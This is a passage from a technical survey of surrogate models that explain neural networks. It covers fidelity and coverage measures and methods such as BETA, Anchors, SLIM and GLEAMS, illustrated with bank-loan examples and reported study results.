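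TreeView explains new examples with predicted labels, so its users rely on the end-to-end figure. High tree fidelity would not help them much if the forests were often wrong. YASENN and cluster paths work from the actual activations, so their users rely on the equivalent of tree fidelity and on the accuracy of any description they are given of each region.

An input can arrive at the wrong leaf and still get the right class, so even end-to-end fidelity is not enough for someone who wants to know how the network reached its answer. Researchers could check for this by measuring how often every cluster label on the path is correct. Thiagarajan and colleagues report neither this figure nor any of the three in the table.

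### Agreement in reasons

Two models can give the same answers for different reasons. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of Quicksort and Mergesort, two sorting programs that always produce the same list by different steps. In the bank's case, suppose everyone with an income above 30 owns a home and nobody else does. A network that tests income and a tree that tests home ownership would agree on all of these customers, but they would disagree about a tenant whose income rose above 30.

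*A Unified Approach to Extract Interpretable Rules from Tree Ensembles* (2024) calls agreement in outputs external fidelity and agreement in the decision process internal fidelity. The usual way to measure internal fidelity is to apply a feature-attribution method, which estimates how much each attribute contributed to an output, to both models. The analyst can then compare the *k* most important attributes:

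$$\text{overlap} = \frac{|\,\text{top}_k(f) \cap \text{top}_k(T)\,|}{k}$$

If the network relies most on income, debt and age, and the tree on income, debt and postcode, the overlap for *k* = 3 is two-thirds. Dembinsky and colleagues describe another option, which is to compare the changes to an input that would alter each model's decision. Similar changes suggest that the two decision boundaries are close together.

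Chlenski and colleagues measured both kinds of agreement between pairs of language models to find out whether an open model can stand in for a closed one. They gave 11 models 3,270 true-or-false questions and recorded how strongly each model favoured one answer. Then they deleted one sentence of the prompt at a time and recorded how much this preference changed. The median squared correlation between models was 0.72 for the outputs and 0.45 for the effects of the deletions.

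Part of this gap arises because good models tend to agree on the right answer. The squared correlation between the outputs of Llama 3-8B and GPT-4o, for example, was 0.66 across all questions, but 0.42 for questions whose answer was true and 0.35 for those whose answer was false. The gap between outputs and reasons also narrowed once the researchers took the correct answer into account, and it reversed on questions that both models got right. These models were trained independently, whereas a surrogate tree is fitted to the model it explains, so the figures do not carry over to trees. They do show that two models' outputs can match closely even when what drives those outputs matches much less.

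Measures of internal agreement need checking too. Chlenski and colleagues found that attention weights, which control how much a language model draws on each part of a text, were very similar across the open models, with a median squared correlation of 0.90. But one model's attention weights explained less than 1% of the variation in another's responses to deletions. A surrogate that matches a network's attention may therefore respond to different evidence. Attribution methods also make errors, and if a method misjudges both models in the same way, it will overstate the overlap between them.

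Researchers use "faithfulness" for both kinds of agreement. Dembinsky and colleagues use it to mean an explanation's technical correctness, as opposed to its plausibility, or how sensible it seems to people. For surrogates, they list 34 papers under "output faithfulness" and three under "internal faithfulness". So a surrogate described as "faithful" is most likely one whose outputs match the original model's.

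### What to publish with the score

Chlenski and colleagues argue that a fidelity measure should be specific to a data set and to the claim it supports. At a minimum, researchers should give the formula, the source and number of test inputs, and whether any of those inputs were used to build the surrogate. They should also give the score that a constant answer would get, the fidelity for each class and leaf, and, if the true labels are known, both models' accuracies on the same inputs. If the surrogate leaves some inputs unexplained, they should report the share it covers alongside the score. A claim about the network's reasons requires a separate measurement of internal fidelity.

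The bank could report that the loan tree and the network gave the same label to 184 of 200 new applications (92%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 87% to 95%), with a kappa of 0.83. Always answering "refuse" would have matched the network on 60%. The tree reproduced 95% of the network's refusals and 88% of its approvals, but it disagreed with the network on 8 of the 30 applications at the leaf for applicants with higher incomes and debts above 10.

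## What does coverage mean, and what does it cost?

The bank could raise the loan tree's fidelity without changing the tree, by giving no explanation at the leaf for higher incomes and debts above 10. At the other two leaves, the tree and the network agree on 162 of 170 applications, or 95%, compared with 92% overall. But 30 of the 200 applicants would then get a decision without a reason. Coverage measures how many applicants still get one, but researchers use the word for three different quantities, and any tree scores 100% on two of them.

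### Data, space and reliability

Rule coverage is the share of the data to which at least one rule applies. Rathore and Tadepalli (2025), in *Generating Part-Based Global Explanations Via Correspondence*, use it for rules that list which visible parts, such as a bird's head and wing, are enough for a network to recognise an object. Their algorithm picks the rule that applies to the most images, then repeatedly adds the one that applies to the most remaining images. They point out that the resulting set of rules is not a surrogate, because the same rule may hold for several classes. An image can therefore count as covered even if the rules don't determine its label.

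Every input to a tree reaches a leaf, so a tree's rule coverage is always 100%. This would be true even if the labels were random, so full coverage is not evidence that a tree is good.

Space coverage is the share of the input space that the rules describe, whether or not any data fall there. A complete tree again scores 100%, so the measure is useful only when an analyst omits some leaves.

| Leaf | Share of applications | Share of the space |
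|---|---|---|
| Income ≤ 30 | 47% | 30% |
| Income > 30, debt ≤ 10 | 38% | 7% |
| Income > 30, debt > 10 | 15% | 63% |

Without the last leaf, the tree still covers 85% of applications but only 37% of the space. The space figure depends on the range of each feature, and would fall to 23.5% if incomes could go up to 200. Space coverage matters to an engineer who expects unusual inputs or customers with larger debts, but a bank that explains decisions to its present customers can reasonably ignore it.

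Reliable coverage is the share of inputs for which the explanation is good enough to use. *Context-Adaptive Inference* (Yao, Jia and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting it for local surrogates, as the fraction of test cases with an acceptable fit, and flagging regions where a global surrogate is unreliable. Unlike the other two quantities, reliable coverage can distinguish a good tree from a bad one, but someone has to decide what counts as acceptable.

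### The trade-off in a tree with four leaves

Suppose a tree has these four leaves:

| Leaf | Reach | Fidelity | Share of all inputs on which tree and network disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.010 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.015 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.030 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.025 |

The disagreements add up to 0.08, so the overall fidelity is 0.92. If the analyst keeps only a set *S* of leaves, and leaf ℓ has reach *r*<sub>ℓ</sub> and fidelity *f*<sub>ℓ</sub>, then

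$$\text{coverage} = \sum_{\ell \in S} r_\ell, \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{\sum_{\ell \in S} r_\ell f_\ell}{\sum_{\ell \in S} r_\ell}$$

If we withhold C and D, coverage is 0.80 and fidelity is 0.775/0.80, or about 0.97. These two leaves receive a fifth of the inputs but account for more than two-thirds of the disagreements.

| Leaves kept | Coverage | Fidelity on covered inputs |
|---|---|---|
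| A, B, C, D | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| A, B, C | 0.95 | 0.94 |
| A, B | 0.80 | 0.97 |
| A | 0.50 | 0.98 |

Dropping the least faithful leaves first gives the highest possible fidelity at each of these levels of coverage, but further gains soon require giving up much more coverage. Dropping D raises fidelity by about two percentage points and lowers coverage by five. Once C and D are dropped, dropping B as well raises fidelity by about one more point and lowers coverage by another 30.

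The tree is no better at 97% than at 92%. A fair comparison with another surrogate would test both at the same coverage, because the other could probably also improve its score by skipping its worst cases. The alternative to withholding a leaf is to divide it with another test, as TREPAN does. TREPAN would divide C first, because it has the most disagreements, although D is the first leaf to withhold.

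An analyst also has to estimate each leaf's fidelity from data, and the leaves that most need to be withheld are often small. In a test set of 200 inputs, about ten would reach D. If the tree and the network agreed on five of them, a 95% confidence interval for D's fidelity would run from about 24% to 76%. By chance, some leaves will look more or less faithful than they are, so the analyst should use one set of inputs to choose which leaves to keep and another to measure the resulting fidelity.

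### Who falls in the dropped leaves?

Coverage can differ greatly between groups even when it is 80% overall. Suppose 900 of 1,000 applicants were born in the country and 100 were born abroad. If 135 of the first group and 65 of the second fall in leaves C and D, the bank withholds 200 explanations in total. It then covers 85% of applicants born in the country but only 35% of those born abroad.

Surrogates tend to fit some groups worse than others. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, tested four explanation methods, including sparse decision trees, on data about income, bar exams, reoffending and deaths in intensive care. Fidelity differed by up to 7% between groups defined by sex or race, and in the worst case a group's fidelity was 21% below the average. The group with the lowest fidelity was not always the minority. When the researchers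 retrained the surrogates to weight the groups more evenly, the gaps often shrank but did not disappear.

Balagopalan and colleagues measured fidelity, not coverage, but a fidelity threshold can turn a gap in fidelity between groups into a gap in coverage. If the tree fits immigrants badly and they are concentrated in a few leaves, the threshold will remove those leaves first. *Trustworthy AI Must Account for Interactions* (2025) warns that uneven fidelity can lead people to trust a model's predictions more for some groups than for others. Withholding the bad explanations at least avoids misleading anyone, but the network still refuses the applicants in those leaves, and they are given no reason that they could challenge.

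The remedy depends on the cause. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) observes that explanations may be worse for a group because the model is biased or because the explanation method makes assumptions that don't suit that group. More tests in the tree might solve the second problem, but if the model is biased, they would only describe the bias more accurately. In either case, the bank should report coverage for each group as well as overall.

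### BETA: coverage as part of the objective

Withholding leaves is a decision an analyst makes after growing the tree. BETA, short for "Black Box Explanations through Transparent Approximations", makes coverage part of the fitting. Lakkaraju, Caruana and colleagues (2017) introduced it in *Interpretable & Explorable Approximations of Black Box Models*. It needs only a black box's inputs and outputs, and it produces rules on two levels. An outer condition picks out a group of inputs, called a neighbourhood, and the inner rules describe how the black box labels the inputs in that group. For the bank, they might be:

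```
if income > 30:
    if debt ≤ 10:              approve
    if debt > 20:              refuse
if income ≤ 30:
    if the applicant rents:    refuse
```

Unlike the leaves of a tree, these rules may not cover every input. None of them applies to someone with an income of 50 and a debt of 15, or to a homeowner with an income of 20. Rules can also overlap, as they would if the first neighbourhood had another rule that approved all homeowners. When two rules conflict, BETA uses the one that agrees with the black box more often. When no rule applies, it uses the black box's most common label among the uncovered training examples. BETA therefore always outputs a label, but no rule explains the label it gives an uncovered input.

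Let rule *i* consist of an outer condition *q<sub>i</sub>*, an inner condition *s<sub>i</sub>* and a label *c<sub>i</sub>*, and let *B* be the black box. For a rule set *R* and a data set *D*, BETA counts

$$\text{disagreement}(R) = \sum_i \big|\{x \in D : x \text{ satisfies } q_i \wedge s_i,\; B(x) \ne c_i\}\big|$$

$$\text{cover}(R) = \big|\{x \in D : x \text{ satisfies } q_i \wedge s_i \text{ for some } i\}\big|$$

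$$\text{overlap}(R) = \sum_i \sum_{j \ne i} \big|\{x \in D : x \text{ satisfies } q_i \wedge s_i \text{ and } q_j \wedge s_j\}\big|$$

Suppose one rule applies to 50 of 100 applicants and another to 40, and five applicants satisfy both. The cover is 85. The overlap is 10, because the formula counts each pair of rules twice. If the network disagrees with the first rule on two applicants and with the second on four, the disagreement is 6. The 15 uncovered applicants add nothing to the disagreement, so an empty rule set would have a perfect disagreement score of zero. Rewarding cover prevents BETA from choosing an empty set.

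Apart from some constants, BETA looks for the rule set that maximises

$$\lambda_1\,\text{cover} - \lambda_2\,\text{disagreement} - \lambda_3\,\text{overlap} - \lambda_4\,\text{conditions} - \lambda_5\,\text{shared attributes}$$

The last two terms count the conditions in the rules and the attributes that appear at both levels. Fixed limits also apply to the number of rules, the number of neighbourhoods and the length of each condition. The analyst can set the weights λ directly or tune them on data.

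The first two weights set a minimum fidelity for each rule. A rule with fidelity *f* that covers *n* new inputs raises the score by *n*[λ<sub>1</sub> − λ<sub>2</sub>(1 − *f*)], before the other penalties. It is worth adding only if its error rate, 1 − *f*, is below λ<sub>1</sub>/λ<sub>2</sub>. If disagreement has ten times the weight of cover, the limit is 10%. In the four-leaf example, this limit would keep leaves A and B and drop C and D.

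Finding the best rule set is NP-hard, so BETA starts with the best single rule and removes or exchanges rules as long as each change raises the score by enough. Lakkaraju and colleagues prove that the resulting set scores at least about a fifth of the maximum. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a new rule covers fewer new inputs when there are already many rules.

This guarantee ensures neither coverage nor fidelity. It requires every term to be non-negative, so the researchers add a large constant to each penalty. With 100 candidate conditions at each level and *N* people in the data, the constant for overlap alone is 100 million times *N*, while cover can be at most *N*. If all the weights are equal, a rule set with no rules scores more than 99.9999% of the maximum. The evidence for BETA therefore comes from its experiments.

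### BETA on depression data

The experiments used medical histories, symptoms and demographic details from about 33,000 people, whom a five-layer neural network classified as depressed or healthy. With five neighbourhoods, BETA's rules agreed with the network on about 85% of people. LIME's local models needed about 20 neighbourhoods to do as well. BETA's rules covered 95% to 98% of the people, with an overlap of 1% to 2%.

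Covering 95% of people is impressive for such a short explanation, but the rules can still be wrong about people they cover. If they agree with the network on 85% of people overall, they must disagree with it on at least a tenth of those they cover. Lakkaraju and colleagues don't report how often the network's answer was "healthy", so it is unclear how much better 85% is than always giving the more common answer.

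They then showed 33 people one of three explanations of the network and asked each person five questions. The explanations were BETA, an ordinary decision set and a decision list, which always covers every case because its last rule applies to any that the earlier rules miss. Another 11 people saw versions of BETA whose neighbourhoods used the attributes in the question.

| Explanation | Correct answers | Average time in seconds |
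|---|---|---|
| Decision list | 83.7% | 368.5 |
| Decision set | 89.2% | 231.1 |
| BETA | 94.5% | 160.1 |
| BETA, adapted to the question | 98.3% | 78.3 |

The differences in time are large, but those in accuracy are small for a study of this size. If the 33 people were divided equally, each explanation received 55 answers, and BETA's group gave three more correct answers than the decision set's. One question was whether the reader could be "absolutely sure" that a 65-year-old woman was healthy. The researchers marked the answers against the explanation, not the network, so someone could be right about the rules but wrong about what the network would do.

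*Faithful and Customizable Explanations of Black Box Models* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2019) presents BETA's successor, MUSE (Model Understanding through Subspace Explanations). MUSE has the same objective but puts more emphasis on letting the user choose the attributes that define the neighbourhoods. For example, a doctor could ask what the network predicts for patients who smoke and don't exercise. The researchers compared MUSE with first dividing people by the chosen attributes and then fitting a separate decision set or decision list to each group. At the same fidelity, MUSE needed 22% fewer rules than the decision sets and 38% fewer than the decision lists.

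The MUSE paper gives the same figures for cover, overlap and the user study, so it should not count as independent confirmation. The papers differ on agreement for rules with ten conditions on average, which is about 85% in the 2017 paper and about 80% in the 2019 paper. According to the 2019 paper's appendix, the researchers lowered the weights step by step until cover fell below 95% or they reached another limit. A cover of 95% to 98% is therefore partly a target they set in advance.

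### Anchors: coverage for a single prediction

BETA trades coverage against fidelity, while a local method called Anchors sets a minimum fidelity and then searches for as much coverage as possible. An anchor is a rule for which the model almost always makes the same prediction when an input satisfies it, whatever the rest of the input is. For one model that judges whether a sentence is positive, the words "not" and "bad" together are an anchor for "positive".

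Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018), in *Anchors*, define a rule's precision and coverage using a distribution 𝒟 of altered inputs. For a model *f*, an input *x* and a rule *A* that applies to *x*,

$$\text{prec}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[f(z) = f(x) \mid A \text{ applies to } z\big], \qquad \text{cov}(A) = \Pr_{z \sim \mathcal{D}}\big[A \text{ applies to } z\big]$$

The algorithm adds conditions until a rule's precision is at least 95% with high confidence, then chooses the qualifying rule with the highest coverage. Precision corresponds to a leaf's fidelity, and coverage corresponds to the leaf's reach. If 𝒟 matched the data, leaves A and B in the four-leaf tree would barely qualify as anchors.

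High precision greatly reduces coverage. Across three data sets and three kinds of model, average precision was between 93% and 99.7%, but the average anchor applied to only 1% to 29% of test cases. Ten chosen anchors together covered about half the cases in one data set. Coverage is lowest for predictions near the decision boundary. To explain why a model gave one man a 57% chance of earning over $50,000, the algorithm needed nine conditions, including his age range, race, occupation and marital status, so the rule applies to hardly anyone else.

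An earlier paper, *Nothing Else Matters* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016), defined coverage differently, as how often people think they can predict the model. It measured this in a study of 26 students, who could answer "I don't know". After seeing one anchor for a model that predicts income, students made a prediction in 43% of cases and were right every time. After one LIME explanation, they made a prediction in 89% of cases and were right 68% of the time. Clear limits on a rule evidently helped the students recognise what they didn't know. The advantage was less consistent after two explanations, when students' predictions on the income data were right 87% of the time with anchors and 90% with LIME.

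### Methods that withhold explanations

YASENN, which groups inputs by their activations at every layer, has two thresholds for withholding an explanation. The first limits the gap between the network's output and the prediction of YASENN's trees. Zharov and colleagues suggest either a fixed maximum or a cut-off that excludes a chosen share of the training examples. The second excludes codes shared by too few training examples. In both cases, the analyst fits the inspector without the excluded examples and gives no explanation for new inputs of the same kind.

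In an experiment with points in a plane, Zharov and colleagues set the first threshold to exclude the 5% of training points with the largest errors. The excluded region lay mostly where data were sparse. This threshold fixes coverage of the training data at 95% but doesn't limit the error. If a maximum error is set instead, coverage depends on how many points fall within it. A new input may have a code that no training example had. They recommend treating this as a warning that the input may be abnormal, though an abnormal input can also have a common code.

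If the analyst can run the network, checking the tree's error on each input is more precise than withholding explanations for whole leaves. In the four-leaf example, the bank could compare the tree's answer with the network's for every applicant and withhold an explanation only when they differ. Coverage would be 92%, and the tree would agree with the network on every explained case. But half the applicants at leaf D would receive a rule that matches the network only 50% of the time at that leaf. A sensible policy would require both agreement on the individual case and a minimum fidelity at the leaf.

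A network's confidence is a poor substitute for these checks. Stradiotti, Teso and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing What You Cannot Explain*, trained a model called REX to recognise low-quality explanations, in this case scores for how much each attribute contributed to a prediction. If the estimated quality is below a threshold, the system withholds both the prediction and the explanation and leaves the decision to a person. The researchers collected ratings of 1,050 explanations of a model's estimates of the chance of scoring from a football shot. REX distinguished good explanations from bad ones with a modest AUC of 0.64. The model's confidence had an AUC of 0.46, and the similarity of a shot to past examples had 0.39, both worse than the 0.5 expected from guessing.

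REX's standard of quality includes whether people find an explanation plausible. A filter for plausibility might have hidden the odd but informative link between fungal nail infections and low risk in Bastani and colleagues' diabetes tree.

*Teaching a Tree to Recover* (Ceder, Freitag and Åkesson, October 2026) describes a system in which a tree answers only the cases it has learned and refers the rest to a language model. The system supervises a simulated warehouse robot that can get stuck behind obstacles. Every two seconds, it receives a report on the robot and decides whether the robot should continue, wait, find a new route or call a person. The language model's answers become rules in the tree. A rule becomes trusted once the language model has given the same answer in two separate episodes, and the tree then handles the situations that rule covers.

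Over 200 warehouse layouts, referrals to the language model fell from 1.8 per episode in the first 25 to 0.1 in the last 25. The tree answered 98% of the reports over the whole training period. Ceder and colleagues then tested the trees without the language model on 20 new layouts. On average, the robot reached its goal or correctly called for help on 18.3 of them, compared with 16.3 when the language model made every decision.

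The 98% measures rule coverage, and easy cases probably account for most of it. The system ordered fewer than three interventions per episode, and an episode typically involves about 25 reports, so the usual answer was to continue. Two confirmations are also weak evidence that a rule matches the language model, since a rule that matched it only half the time would pass two independent checks a quarter of the time. Once the system accepts a rule, it no longer queries the language model about the situations that rule covers.

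A trusted rule can also faithfully copy bad advice from the language model. The model gave the tree a rule to wait whenever a pedestrian was on the route, which seemed to work because the pedestrian usually walked on. Ceder and colleagues tested such rules by replaying each episode without the intervention. Ten of the waits were unnecessary or harmful, and the system retired the rule. In a separate experiment that repeated the same layouts, the language model sometimes gave the tree the same rule again.

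## How do trees compare with other simple models of a whole network?

An ordinary tree covers every input but gives the same answer for all inputs in a leaf. Other surrogates also cover every input but are complex in different ways. Some use a curve for each attribute and never divide the space, some put an equation in each leaf, and some test weighted sums of many attributes instead of one attribute at a time.

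Two small networks show why no single form is always best. The first, described earlier, approves anyone whose income exceeds their debt. A tree with one test matched it on at most 75% of evenly spread applicants, but the formula "income minus debt" matches it exactly. The second approves applicants who either own a home or have a guarantor, but not both. A tree with three tests reproduces it exactly, but a formula that adds *a* points for a home and *b* points for a guarantor cannot. The two approved combinations score *a* and *b*, and the two refused ones score 0 and *a* + *b*. Both pairs have the same total, so if both approved scores are above a threshold, at least one refused score is too.

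### One curve per attribute

Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, approximated a network's score *F*(*x*) with a sum:

$$F(x) \approx h_0 + \sum_i h_i(x_i)$$

Here *h*<sub>0</sub> is a constant and *h<sub>i</sub>*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is the contribution of attribute *i* when its value is *x<sub>i</sub>*. Each *h<sub>i</sub>* is a curve that plots the attribute's contribution against its value. The algorithm fits all the curves together to minimise the average squared difference between the sum and the network's score, so it needs only the network's outputs.

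To explain a decision, the reader takes one value from each curve and adds them to the constant. In the bank's case, the constant might be −1, an income of 60 might contribute 3, and a debt of 40 might contribute −2.5. The total is −0.5, just below a threshold of zero, so the bank refuses. The reader can study each curve on its own, whereas the meaning of a test in a tree depends on the tests above it.

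The curves can also reveal an unwanted trend. Tan and colleagues examined a network trained on credit data published by the scoring company FICO, which expected 16 attributes to move the prediction in a known direction. One curve, for the number of months since the applicant's latest credit account opened, sloped the wrong way. The researchers then varied this attribute for every applicant, and the network's prediction rose for 70% of them when it should have fallen. A small tree might never test this attribute, and even a large one would spread the attribute's effect over many branches.

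On five data sets, the fitted curves were at least as faithful to the network as curves from three other methods. For loan risk, their root mean squared error (RMSE) against the network was about 1.7, compared with 3.9 for partial dependence, which sets an attribute to the same value for everyone and averages the network's outputs. The fit was still loose for some data, such as hourly bike rentals, where the curves differed from the network by an RMSE of 0.92, while the network differed from the actual rentals by only 0.38.

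These fidelity results do not include trees. An expanded version of the work, *Considerations When Learning Additive Explanations for Black-Box Models* (Tan, Hooker and colleagues, 2018; published in *Machine Learning* in 2023), adds trees and sparse linear models. But it compares all the surrogates with the true outcomes rather than with the network's outputs.

| | Bike rentals (RMSE) | Loan risk (RMSE) | Telescope data (AUC) | Pneumonia (AUC) | Credit (AUC) |
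|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.38 | 1.91 | 0.941 | 0.822 | 0.794 |
| Sparse linear model | 1.39 | 3.45 | 0.869 | 0.821 | 0.792 |
| Additive curves | 0.98 | 2.35 | 0.908 | 0.822 | 0.794 |
| Curves plus pairs of attributes | 0.60 | 2.13 | 0.908 | 0.822 | 0.794 |
| Decision tree | 0.60 | 2.66 | 0.914 | 0.794 | 0.782 |

(Lower is better for RMSE, and higher for AUC.)

For pneumonia and credit, even the linear model does about as well as the network, so a more complicated surrogate would add little. For bike rentals, the tree easily beats the curves, but only because it is large. A depth-six tree with 64 leaves had an RMSE of 1.0, about the same as the 0.98 for the additive curves for 12 attributes, so the tree that reached 0.60 must have been deeper. Tan and colleagues describe the 64-leaf tree as the smallest that matched the curves' fidelity, but 1.0 and 0.98 seem to be errors against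 the actual rentals. The curves' error against the network was 0.92, and there is no corresponding figure for that tree.

### What the curves leave out

Two attributes interact when the effect of one depends on the value of the other. Tan and colleagues studied how interactions affect the fit of additive curves by training networks on formulas they had written. For a formula without interactions, the curves matched the network with an RMSE of 0.08. After the researchers added three interaction terms and retrained the network, the RMSE rose to 0.35.

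One of the added terms was *x*<sub>1</sub>*x*<sub>2</sub>, with both attributes spread evenly between −1 and 1. With either attribute held fixed, the term averages to zero over the other, so neither attribute's curve changes. Yet the term can move the output by as much as 1 in either direction. Its root mean square is 1/3, so if the network learned it properly, this term alone accounts for nearly all of the 0.35.

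Another term, |*x*<sub>3</sub>|<sup>2|*x*<sub>4</sub>|</sup>, does leave a trace. Its average over *x*<sub>3</sub> is

$$\frac{1}{2|x_4| + 1}$$

which adds a sharp peak to the curve for *x*<sub>4</sub> at zero. A reader would naturally take the peak for an effect of *x*<sub>4</sub> alone.

The bike data contain an interaction of this kind. On working days, demand is highest from 7 to 9 in the morning and from 5 to 7 in the evening, but at weekends it peaks between 10 and 4. A single curve for the hour has to blend the two patterns. A tree can test for a working day first and then treat the hour differently on each side. The additive model can add a term for the pair, shown as a coloured grid instead of a curve. Adding pairs reduced the RMSE from 0.98 to 0.60, but 12 attributes form 66 possible pairs, and a surrogate with many of them would be hard to read.

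Correlated attributes cause a different problem. Tan and colleagues doubled the recorded rentals whenever the temperature was between 15 and 18 and retrained the network. The curve for temperature developed a bump, as it should, but so did the curve for how warm it felt, which is almost perfectly correlated with temperature. The second bump isn't necessarily a mistake, because the network may well have used both attributes, but it means a reader can't interpret either curve without the other.

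### Which do people read better?

Tan and colleagues also showed each of 50 people with some training in machine learning one surrogate for the bike network. In the main comparison, 12 people saw five curves and 12 saw a tree of depth four that used the same five attributes. The two surrogates had similar errors, 1.07 for the curves and 1.16 for the tree.

| Task | Five curves | Tree of depth four |
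|---|---|---|
| Ranked the top two attributes correctly | 75% | 58% |
| Ranked all five correctly | 45% | 0% |
| Calculated the effect of a warmer day | 33% | 25% |
| Found an error in the data | 33% | 8% |
| Average time | 11.7 minutes | 17.5 minutes |

Nine of the 12 people with curves also described the morning and evening peaks in demand, and nobody with the tree did. But most of the questions were about an attribute's overall effect, which a curve shows directly. The tree did much better when it was small and the question was about a particular case. All seven readers with a tree of depth two correctly calculated how a change in temperature would affect the prediction, compared with one of the seven who had two curves. The groups are small (33% against 25% is a difference of one person), so the study is better evidence about which tasks suit each form than about which form is better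 overall.

Bastani and colleagues' earlier study fits this pattern, since people answered questions about patients more accurately with a tree than with a rule list. A loan officer explaining one refusal would probably prefer a short path through a tree, while a regulator who wants to know how age affects decisions in general would probably prefer a curve.

### Equations in the leaves

A model-based tree combines the two forms. Each leaf contains a small equation instead of a single number, so attributes can still affect the output within a leaf. *Interpretation of black box models using tree-based surrogate models* (Loibl, 2023) describes the ideal case, in which the cuts account for the interactions between attributes and each leaf's equation contains only main effects, the effects an attribute has regardless of the values of the others.

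This changes what counts as a good cut. CART looks for the cut that makes the outputs on each side as uniform as possible. An algorithm called SLIM (surrogate locally-interpretable models) fits an equation to each side and looks for the cut that leaves the smallest errors:

$$\min_{j,\,s}\Big[\min_{\theta_L}\sum_{x_j \le s}\big(f(x) - M(x;\theta_L)\big)^2 + \min_{\theta_R}\sum_{x_j > s}\big(f(x) - M(x;\theta_R)\big)^2\Big]$$

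Here *f* is the black box, *j* is the attribute to cut, *s* is the threshold, and *M* is the equation, with coefficients *θ<sub>L</sub>* on the left and *θ<sub>R</sub>* on the right.

A network might score homeowners by income minus debt, and renters by income minus three times debt. The scores vary widely with income and debt, so CART would cut on those attributes repeatedly. SLIM's equations already account for income and debt, and the only remaining error comes from using the same weight on debt for both groups. One cut on home ownership removes that error, so the tree needs only two leaves.

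The method works well only if the equations can fit the main effects. If the benefit of a higher income levels off at some point, a straight line can't fit the bend, so SLIM approximates it with cuts. SLIM can avoid this by fitting curves in the leaves, but that gives the reader more to study.

SLIM tries every possible cut, which favours attributes with many possible thresholds. Three older algorithms, MOB, CTree and GUIDE, choose the attribute with a statistical test before looking for a threshold. GUIDE, for example, tests whether an equation's predictions tend to be too high for some values of an attribute and too low for others. Herbinger, Loibl and colleagues compared all four algorithms on simulated data, with 1,000 training examples and 100 runs per setting.

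The algorithms differed most when the interactions were abrupt. In one formula, the slope of attribute *x*<sub>2</sub> was −8, 0, 8 or 16, depending on two yes-no conditions. At the comparison's main setting, SLIM and GUIDE always produced four leaves, one for each slope. MOB and CTree tended to cut on *x*<sub>2</sub> itself, which led to many more leaves and lower fidelity.

Smooth interactions were harder. For the formula *x*<sub>1</sub> + 4*x*<sub>2</sub> + 3*x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub>, the slope of *x*<sub>2</sub> changes continuously with *x*<sub>3</sub>, so every cut is only an approximation. The black box was XGBoost, an ensemble of trees in which each new tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. SLIM's R² against it on test data depended on how readily it made further cuts:

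| Average number of leaves | R² |
|---|---|
| 2.3 | 0.963 |
| 7.3 | 0.981 |
| 14.3 | 0.991 |

A single linear equation would have an R² of about 0.85 on this formula. The first cut therefore accounts for most of the tree's improvement over that equation, and another 12 leaves add less than three percentage points. Herbinger and colleagues recommend considering an additive model with pairwise terms when interactions are smooth, since one grid could represent *x*<sub>2</sub>*x*<sub>3</sub> directly.

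None of the black boxes in these simulations was a neural network, and the researchers gave each one the correct interactions in advance. The results are good evidence about how the four algorithms choose cuts, but weaker evidence about how many leaves a tree would need to explain a network trained on real data.

Visani, Stanzione and Garreau (2024), in *GLEAMS*, applied a variant of MOB to neural networks. GLEAMS spreads points evenly over the whole input space, queries the black box at each one, and cuts the space into boxes with a linear equation in each. It stops cutting a box when the equation's R² exceeds 0.95 or too few points remain. Unlike BETA's rules, the boxes leave no gaps, so every input has an explanation ready in the form of its box's coefficients. The importance of attribute *j* for the whole model is

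$$I_j = \frac{1}{V(\mathcal{X})}\sum_R V(R)\,\big|\beta_j^R\big|$$

where *V*(*R*) is the volume of box *R*, *V*(𝒳) is the volume of the whole space, and *β<sub>j</sub><sup>R</sup>* is the attribute's coefficient in that box. If income has a coefficient of 0.5 in four-fifths of the space and −2 in the rest, its importance is 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8. Large regions with few inputs, such as the bank's leaf for higher incomes and debts above 10, count heavily in this average.

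The 0.95 rule guarantees less fidelity than it seems to. With *d* attributes, a linear equation has *d* + 1 coefficients and can pass exactly through *d* + 1 points. For data with fewer than 20 attributes, GLEAMS allows a box to shrink to about that many points, so the equations in some boxes may fit their own points well but other points badly.

Visani and colleagues used a rank correlation to measure whether attributes with larger coefficients had a larger effect on the prediction. They do not report R² on new inputs. Within the boxes of a network for wine quality, the correlation was 0.77, compared with 0.53 for SHAP, which calculates how much each attribute contributed to a single output. For house prices it was −0.19, against 0.82 for SHAP, and for Parkinson's disease it was 0.01, against 0.55, so the coefficients for these two networks do not show which attributes matter. The researchers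 attribute the poor results to the larger number of attributes and expect more query points to help.

### Trees made from local explanations

SHAP explanations of single predictions become much less accurate when an analyst averages them. On the bike data, Tan and colleagues found that individual SHAP explanations reproduced actual rentals about as well as the network did, with an RMSE of 0.37. Averaging the explanations into one curve per attribute raised the RMSE to 1.02. Grouping similar explanations before averaging them should lose less accuracy.

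*Global Model Interpretation via Recursive Partitioning* (Yang, Rangarajan and Ranka, 2018) introduces GIRP, a method that grows a tree from how much each attribute contributed to each prediction. For every possible cut on an attribute, the algorithm compares that attribute's average contribution on the two sides, and it chooses the cut with the largest difference. Suppose income contributes 2 and 1 to the scores of two applicants who earn more than 30, and −1 and −2 to the scores of two who earn less. The averages are 1.5 and −1.5, so the difference for a cut at 30 is 3. The tree shows where an attribute starts to raise or lower the score, but its cuts aren't chosen to reproduce the network's output.

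*Equi-explanation Maps* (Chowdhury, Rahimi and Allan, 2022) also groups inputs by their explanations. Each region is a union of boxes that share one set of linear weights, so two distant parts of the space can have the same explanation. A tree would need a separate leaf for each part.

Natesan Ramamurthy, Vinzamuri and colleagues, in *Model Agnostic Multilevel Explanations*, build their tree from the bottom up. Their method, MAME, starts with a separate linear explanation *θ<sub>i</sub>* for each training example, as LIME does, and gradually forces them together. With numerical attributes, it minimises

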